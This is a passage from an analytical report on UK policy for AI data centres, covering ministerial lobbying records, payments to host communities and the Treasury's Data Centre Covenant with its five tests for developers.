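Official records give some support to residents' complaint that nobody asked them. *Zoned Out*, published by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption on 27 October 2026, examined who met ministers and the most senior civil servants about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. It drew on government meeting records and on freedom of information requests made to fill some of the gaps.

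The group found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups on data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met no environmental organisations and two community groups, both after the government had decided to put a Growth Zone in their area. It also found that the government had held no national public consultation on the zones or on AI data centres in general.

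*Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) gives more detail. Its author is the same David Powell who attacked the "land grab", and he advised Spotlight on the report, so he is not an independent witness. By his account, ministers met 137 different businesses. Businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministers' meetings, which is lower than the 84% because it counts organisations instead of meetings. In the three months before the government published its November 2025 plan for the zones, all 30 outside parties that ministers met about AI infrastructure were businesses.

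Half of the ten councils and devolved governments affected by the five zones had no contact with ministers or top officials before the decision, apart from their formal applications. A Welsh Cabinet Secretary had a 15-minute video call with a junior minister. Developers carried out any consultation with residents. Vantage, for example, asked people in Bridgend "why do you think data centres are important to Wales?"

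The government also relied on developers for some of its figures. It admitted that its estimate of jobs in the North East zone came from the data centres' developer, and that it had scaled that number down to produce 3,400 jobs for Lanarkshire. Nobody had committed the £20 billion of investment it advertised for the North East, which was an estimate of the cost of building enough data centres to use the site's electricity supply.

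Some of the imbalance is to be expected, because ministers have to talk to the private companies they want to build data centres. The number of meetings also does not show how much influence anybody had. Officials below the top ranks may have met other groups without those meetings appearing in the figures. The government has repeatedly claimed to have engaged with environmental organisations, but Smoke (2026), in *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres*, found no evidence for this.

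The records probably miss more contact with business than with anybody else. Special advisers don't have to declare meetings with lobbyists, and ministers don't have to report WhatsApp messages or impromptu phone calls, according to Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026). One adviser to the prime minister reportedly held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies.

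Transparency International's count of lobbying contacts, which covers AI generally and includes members of the Scottish Parliament, rose from 42 in 2022 to almost 500 in 2025. A large rise was likely anyway, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The content of the Scottish meetings is more revealing. Of those held since 2022, 63% involved a case for more AI or more infrastructure, and 9% discussed the risks of AI.

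Spotlight wants a pause on new zones and AI data centres until strict rules are in place. The Green Party quickly took up its findings, accusing Labour of being "charmed by corporate lobbyists" (Barber (2026), in *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’*). Whether or not a pause is justified, this is a difficulty for the Prosperity Compact, because the businesses that would sign it have been meeting ministers for two years, while the regions and citizens have hardly begun to.

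### Payments to host communities

A compact would presumably offer communities something in return for accepting data centres. The Growth Zones already do this through initial grants of up to £5 million and, in England, extra business rates revenue for councils.

There is a strong case that paying local residents is fair. A data centre in Northumberland may serve customers in London or Frankfurt, while the noise, building work and loss of open land affect people nearby. Without payments, they would be worse off so that everybody else could gain. If AI makes the country tens of billions of pounds richer, they should get a share.

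Critics can reply that the money is meant to buy consent. This is easy to argue because the taskforce presents the compact as a way to win people over before opposition spreads, and several of the companies involved would profit if it worked. Buller suggests that the public might treat the taskforce's warning as "an open challenge". A grant to the council also does not reduce noise from generators, and the offer may insult people who object to losing their view.

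The critics have some support in English planning law. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a wind turbine in Gloucestershire, that a council could not count the developer's promised donations to the community as a reason to grant permission. Councils can take a payment into account only if it addresses the effects of the development itself. A voluntary fund under the compact might fail this test, but business rates avoid the problem because they are a tax that every occupier pays.

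A payment can buy residents' consent only if that consent is needed. If a minister decides on a 500-megawatt site with a presumption in favour of approval, it isn't needed, and the money is compensation. The amount may be fair, but accepting it doesn't show that residents agreed to the site. If a council could still refuse permission, a payment offered before the decision looks much more like an inducement.

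The sums may be too small to buy much in either case. If a data centre brings a council £8 million a year in extra business rates, that is £27 each in a county of 300,000 people, which they will notice, if at all, as slightly better roads. The few hundred people who live next to the site get no more than everybody else. A fund for those households alone would be cheaper and fairer, though it would look more like a bribe.

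Some American voters asked for protection and control instead of cash. A measure in Grove City, Ohio, set community standards that the city can enforce, and one in Perry, Ohio, required developers seeking certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees. The Texas campaign suggests that subsidies for data centres cause particular resentment. A local organiser told Ruddock that rural voters saw politicians closing schools while "giving billions to data centers". Britain's electricity discounts could provoke the same reaction, since a data centre in Lanarkshire may get cheaper power while nearby households pay the normal price.

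Paying communities therefore need not mean trying to buy their support. The offer would have to follow an honest account of the site's noise, water use and permanent jobs, and residents would need some real power over the result, even if only over its conditions. The draft policy on large data centres moves in the opposite direction, and a compact that left it unchanged would mean asking citizens to consent to decisions they can't affect.

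### Whether Britain has a year

The speed of the American reaction is the best argument for the taskforce's 12-month figure. By Ruddock's account, opposition there spread over about a year and by the end was winning nearly every vote. British campaigns were attracting national attention by August 2026. If they developed at the same rate, Britain would reach a similar point in the second half of 2027, close to the taskforce's deadline. The taskforce may have reasoned this way, although "we think of roughly 12 months" sounds more like a judgement than a calculation.

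The British political calendar gives some independent support for the 12-month deadline. Councils across Scotland and Wales, and many in England, are due to hold elections in May 2027. Candidates can campaign against particular data centres, as Brown and Talarico did, and councillors who win that way will find it difficult to sign a compact. Ministers are also likely to settle the draft policy on large sites around then, after which it would be harder to change.

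Nothing in the evidence shows that it will be too late to act after October 2027. The deadline assumes that public opinion won't recover once it turns against data centres, but one year of American experience can only show how fast it turned. Britain also has far fewer data centres per person than Ohio and no local ballots on them. Most of its large sites won't open for several years, and each will bring its own dispute about noise and water when it does. A compact signed in 2027 would have to survive those disputes, so its terms matter more than when it is signed.

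The companies behind the taskforce also have commercial reasons to want a quick agreement, but rushing it could defeat its purpose. According to Spotlight on Corruption, Germany, Canada and Ireland all held substantial public consultations on their data centre strategies, which led to tougher environmental requirements. A similar British consultation would take up much of the 12 months. If the taskforce skipped it to meet the deadline, the agreement would include only people who were already talking to each other, and residents in Bideford and Auchtertool would be left out of another decision.

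## The Data Centre Covenant and the government's response

On 28 October 2026, five days after IT Pro reported on the blueprint, the Treasury published its own terms for data centre developers. The Data Centre Covenant, which accompanied John Healey's first Budget as chancellor, sets five tests, on electricity bills, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. The government encourages all data centres to meet them, but only "strategic" ones that do will get special help, mainly with connecting to the grid.

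HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) argues that the NHS, defence and other critical services can't depend entirely on overseas data centres, and that Britain will only build enough of its own if communities see some benefit. It puts the country's needs at 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, while Clark and colleagues give the same figure for all data centres. Some of the 2 gigawatts Britain already has is used for ordinary websites and company records, so on the Treasury's wording the country has to build more than 4 gigawatts.

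The rest of the Budget helps explain why electricity bills come first. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) made cheaper energy a priority, with a £100 payment for many English households and a promise to add no new policy costs to bills before a spending review in 2027. Data centres that pushed up household bills would have undermined this. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported that the Budget also included more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. By contrast, the Covenant mostly offers developers priority and ministers' attention.

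### The five tests

To meet the test on electricity bills, a developer must cover any energy costs its data centre creates, support clean power and security of supply, and make "credible commitments" for the grid capacity it requests. The commitments are the easiest of these to check. In July, Ofgem proposed new requirements to deter speculative requests, after the queue for connections had grown from 41 to 125 gigawatts (Bambridge, 2026, *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’ data centers*). One proposal is a commitment fee, which would help because a developer who pays a large fee for 500 megawatts probably intends to use that capacity.

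The energy costs that a data centre creates are harder to work out. The Treasury hopes that new data centres will lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the energy system. Suppose the fixed costs are £10 billion a year and customers use 300 terawatt-hours, so they pay 3.3p per kilowatt-hour towards these costs. If data centres used another 30 terawatt-hours and the grid needed no expansion, this would fall to 3.0p. If the grid needed an extra £1 billion a year to serve them, the saving would disappear. Any cost above that would raise other customers' bills unless the data centres paid it.

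The community test requires strategic developers to agree a Local Benefit Plan, which commits them to "substantial investment" in local priorities such as transport, parks and town centres. The amount should reflect the size of the development. It comes on top of what developers already pay through planning obligations and the Community Infrastructure Levy, a charge that councils can set on new buildings. Residents should have "a meaningful say in how these benefits are designed and allocated", though this gives them no influence over whether the data centre goes ahead.

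The environmental test contains the Covenant's only numerical standard. Developers should design new data centres for a *power usage effectiveness* of 1.3 or lower, which is the total electricity a site uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. At 1.3, every 100 megawatts for the computers requires another 30 for cooling and other equipment. The standard isn't very demanding for the biggest companies, since Google has for years reported an average of about 1.1 for its own data centres. It also applies to the design, so a site that performed worse in practice could arguably still meet it.

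Developers should also limit their use of public water, for example with sealed cooling loops, and supply waste heat to nearby buildings where there is a viable user. Strategic data centres should report every year on their energy, water, emissions and heat reuse. That would fill some gaps in what regulators know about water use, but the government will only "strongly encourage" existing operators to do the same.

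On employment, the Treasury wants developers to create local jobs that last beyond construction, offer paid apprenticeships, and favour British suppliers. Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a detailed summary on a small news site, adds that the most important sites must make a "meaningful contribution" to British AI hardware. This may be difficult because the government is still paying companies to develop the British chips it has in mind. A developer could perhaps test early versions or promise to buy chips later.

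Under the security test, data centres should give the NHS and other public services secure and reliable access to compute. Operators should also work with the National Cyber Security Centre, share relevant information with the government, and take part in exercises on which services to prioritise in an emergency. In a shortage, a hospital's scan analysis might come before a company's marketing chatbot. Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't mention a requirement that operators be British. The test would not have prevented the loss of Anthropic's models in June.

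Ministers will probably be the main judges. The government plans a Ministerial Control Centre, chaired by the AI minister and supported by the Exchequer Secretary to the Treasury and energy ministers. It would bring together some of the departments whose separate responsibilities have slowed data centres down. But the Treasury has not said who would assess the tests on bills, communities or the environment. Ofgem could assess grid commitments, and councils could help judge the local plans, but ministers have not explained how this would work.

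### What strategic projects receive

The most valuable benefit is an earlier grid connection. According to Bot Mutiny, the government will use powers in the Planning and Infrastructure Act to reserve connections for strategic sites and reallocate capacity when other projects leave the queue. It will also work with the electricity system operator and network companies to find places that may have capacity before 2030.

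The government will also help developers of strategic sites take over connection contracts from other data centre projects. If a speculative developer has a contract to connect in 2028 but no customers, a strategic project due to connect in 2033 could take over that contract. This would bring scarce capacity into use sooner, but it could also reward speculation if the first developer can charge for giving up its place.

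"Exceptionally strategic" projects may generate their own electricity on site, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for a connection. The government says it will allow this only temporarily, under tight control, and only where its other measures can't provide capacity in time.

The government has said less about how strategic status helps with planning. The Control Centre is supposed to speed up planning. Developers in England can already opt to have a minister decide their application, and the draft national policy sets out the criteria for those decisions. That route is separate from the Covenant, so a developer could use it without meeting the five tests.

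### Whether the tests are enforceable

Clark and colleagues describe the Covenant as voluntary. A data centre that fails a test loses its claim to special help, but Bot Mutiny found no penalty or enforcement mechanism. Existing laws on water, noise and pollution still apply to every site.

Withholding help could still be an effective sanction against developers that lack a grid connection, because a connection is worth a great deal to them. It will have much less effect on developers that already have one. They can ignore the Covenant and build, so the tests may have the least influence over the projects that will open first.

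The government also has less leverage once it has delivered its side of the bargain. A developer could promise 100 apprenticeships, receive its connection and then offer only 30. Ministers would be very unlikely to disconnect a working data centre that the NHS relied on. They would do better to put the promises in a contract before reserving the capacity, and require repayments if the developer broke them.

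Planning obligations could achieve part of this, but only for matters connected with the development, such as a road junction that the site's lorries will use. The Treasury may have avoided this limit by making the Local Benefit Plan a condition of grid help rather than of planning permission.

### How a large data centre might fare

Suppose a developer wants to build a 500-megawatt data centre in the English Midlands for £10 billion. The network company has offered a connection in 2033, but the developer wants one in 2029. The developer's application might look like this.

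| Test | What the developer offers | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Pays for grid upgrades and cuts demand by 100 MW when supplies are short | Pass, if ministers accept its figures for the costs |
| Local communities | £20 million for buses, a park and the town centre | Unclear, because "substantial" has no minimum |
| Environment | Power usage effectiveness of 1.25, sealed-loop cooling, heat for a hospital | Pass |
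| Jobs and industry | 400 permanent jobs, 40 apprenticeships, a small trial of British chips | Unclear on the chips |
| Security | Reserved compute for the NHS, cooperation with the National Cyber Security Centre | Pass |

The environmental benefit is sound in theory, but the effect would be modest. At full power, the site would use 500 megawatts, with 400 for the computers and 100 for cooling and other equipment. If it ran at three-quarters of capacity on average, it would give off about 375 megawatts of heat, because nearly all the electricity it used would end up as heat. A hospital that needed 5 megawatts of heat would take just over 1% of that.

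The £20 million for the community is 0.2% of the project's cost. If the developer expected to make £200 million a year after financing costs, opening four years early could be worth up to £800 million, 40 times the community's £20 million. Ministers could therefore ask for considerably more. A published formula, such as a fixed sum per megawatt, would help a small council negotiate with a much richer company.

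Even if the project passed all five tests, it might not qualify as strategic, because the government has said it will publish the definition and some additional criteria later. Competition will be strong. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) reports from Ofgem's consultation that 40 data centre projects of at least 500 megawatts are waiting for connections. Together they would use 31.4 gigawatts, an average of 785 megawatts each. If Britain needs 4 more gigawatts by 2030, there is room for about five projects of that average size, or about seven if the whole 6 gigawatts has to be new.

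If no connection were available by 2029, the developer could ask to be treated as exceptionally strategic and install gas turbines. At the same average use, the site would need about 3.3 terawatt-hours a year. Generating that from gas would release well over a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, far outweighing the benefit of heating the hospital. The Covenant's environmental standards would still apply to the building, but the government would have accepted a large increase in emissions to open it sooner.

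The outcome would also depend on the site's location. A developer in Fife could seek the same help with the grid, but the Scottish authorities would still be responsible for planning.

### The industry's reaction

Developers welcomed the promise of faster connections. Peter Griffiths, chairman of Argyll Data Development, said the government had "finally recognised" that AI depends on electricity as much as investment (Koopman, 2026, *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*). He added that the real test would be how quickly ministers turned planned capacity into working infrastructure.

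A project involving one of the blueprint's backers had just shown why this matters. Koopman reports that Microsoft withdrew from a major AI data centre it had planned with Nscale in Essex, after delays in securing power threatened the timetable. This is evidently the Loughton site, so Nscale has lost its partner on the best-known example of the kind of project the taskforce wants more of.

Weak demand may be another obstacle, besides power. The research group Science Works found that only 13% of Britain's planned data centre capacity is under construction, and that more than two-fifths has no announced tenants. Will Stone, one of the researchers, told Koopman that demand for computing power in Britain "might be low too". Some developers may have customers they can't name yet. But if demand is weak, faster connections will mostly help companies build data centres before anyone wants to use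 them. Ministers could reduce that risk by giving strategic status only to projects with signed customers.

Uncertainty about the rules could cause delay. Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reports that lawyers have warned the unclear conditions could complicate developers' choices. A company has little reason to commit to a site now if a definition published in the spring could determine whether it is near the front of the queue or at the back.

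Langford (2026), who works for the energy supplier Smartest Energy, also thought the policy incomplete. *The Data Centre Covenant's missing piece* called it the clearest sign yet that grid access is the main barrier, but argued that suppliers, developers and operators need to plan growth together. Smartest Energy would gain from involving suppliers earlier. The argument is still reasonable, because a grid connection lets a data centre draw power but somebody has to contract for the power itself.

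Simon Jones, head of responsible investment at the consultancy Hymans Robertson, noticed the tension in the environmental terms. He said in Actuarial Post's *Budget 2026 and the Data Centre Covenant* that the policy links support to clean power and local benefits but allows "some compromise" for strategic projects. He also encouraged investors to respond to the consultation on the draft planning policy, which might offer a better chance than the Covenant to set binding conditions.

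### The charge that it lacks teeth

Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland called the Covenant "completely lacking in teeth" and warned that it would "throw our climate commitments under the bus". Alexander reports that Jones fears Britain will repeat Ireland's mistakes. Data centres used about 15% of Ireland's electricity in 2021 and 23% by 2025. When the grid around Dublin could no longer take new connections, developers turned to gas turbines on their own sites. Paul Murphy, a member of the Irish parliament, told Alexander that data centres had absorbed all the renewable capacity Ireland had added since 2017.

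Britain is much less dependent on data centres than Ireland, and a strict limit on gas turbines could prevent Ireland's outcome. But developers of several large projects, including sites near Slough and Cardiff, are already considering turbines. The government's estimate of what the country needs is also at the top of the range in the system operator's long-term scenarios, which have 4 to 6 gigawatts of data centres connected across Great Britain by 2030.

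A government spokesperson told Alexander that data centres were "a vital part of our economy", and that ministers expected them to use clean, British power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances". This answers the concern about gas if the government defines those circumstances narrowly. The spokesperson did not say what would happen to a developer that broke its promises, so the complaint about weak enforcement remains unanswered.

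Jones is largely right about the document as it stands, but underrates how much developers want grid connections. Denmark has taken a harder line by publishing an emergency law that puts data centres last in the queue for the grid, while Britain intends to move the most favoured ones to the front.

### The Covenant and the Prosperity Compact

The government describes the Covenant as a "clear offer" of faster delivery in return for responsible development (quoted in Woollacott, 2026, *Data Centre Covenant*). The Prosperity Compact also involves an exchange between business and the public, but it is much broader and its terms are less developed.

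| | Data Centre Covenant | Prosperity Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Government policy | Industry taskforce's proposal |
| Parties | Government and developers | Government, business, regions and citizens |
| Subject | Data centres | Infrastructure, workforce skills and "digital destiny" |
| What business gives | Five tests to meet | Not specified |
| What business gets | Help with the grid and planning | Not specified |
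| Role of communities | A say in how to spend local benefits | A party to the agreement |
| Who leads | Ministerial Control Centre | Nobody named |
| Timetable | Published in October 2026, key definition to follow | Agreement by October 2027 |
| Legal force | Voluntary, but a condition of special help | Not specified |

The Covenant covers only half of the taskforce's case. It would train apprentices to build and run data centres, but would not help workers such as accountants and nurses learn to use AI. A wider agreement could still include them.

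The Covenant makes the compact harder to negotiate on data centres. Priority on the grid is probably the most valuable thing ministers can offer developers, and they have now offered it on terms they set themselves. Businesses therefore have less reason to make further promises in a compact, unless the government asks for more in its definition of "strategic". That definition could also include the regions and citizens, for example by requiring a council's agreement before a site qualifies. Under the current Covenant, communities can help choose local benefits, such as a park or a bus route, but they aren't a party to the deal.

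### Timing and a reply to the taskforce

The Covenant's announcement five days after the blueprint is weak evidence that the blueprint led to it. Much of what the Treasury published was already government policy or under discussion. The plan to free grid capacity from speculative projects dates from November 2025, and Ofgem made its proposals in July 2026. The Covenant also relies on cooperation between the Treasury, the energy department and the AI minister, and they would normally need far longer than five days to agree such a policy.

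It is not known when officials drafted the Covenant. Collins (2026), in *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*, described the plan more than two hours before it appeared on the government's website, but this shows only that the news was out by that morning. The taskforce might have shared its ideas with ministers before publishing them. It is at least as likely that the taskforce and the government were reacting to the same problem, since Clark and colleagues say the government published the Covenant amid growing local opposition.

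It is also unclear whether ministers have replied to the taskforce directly. The Treasury's introduction to the Covenant does not mention Project SAIL or the Prosperity Compact. In November, Healey said that Britain had to develop more data centres but warned against a "free-for-all", and he was ready to back those that "provide the community benefits and can help build public trust" (Jarvis, 2026, *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"*). The taskforce could agree with all of this, but these remarks commit the chancellor to the Covenant's approach and not to a compact with citizens.
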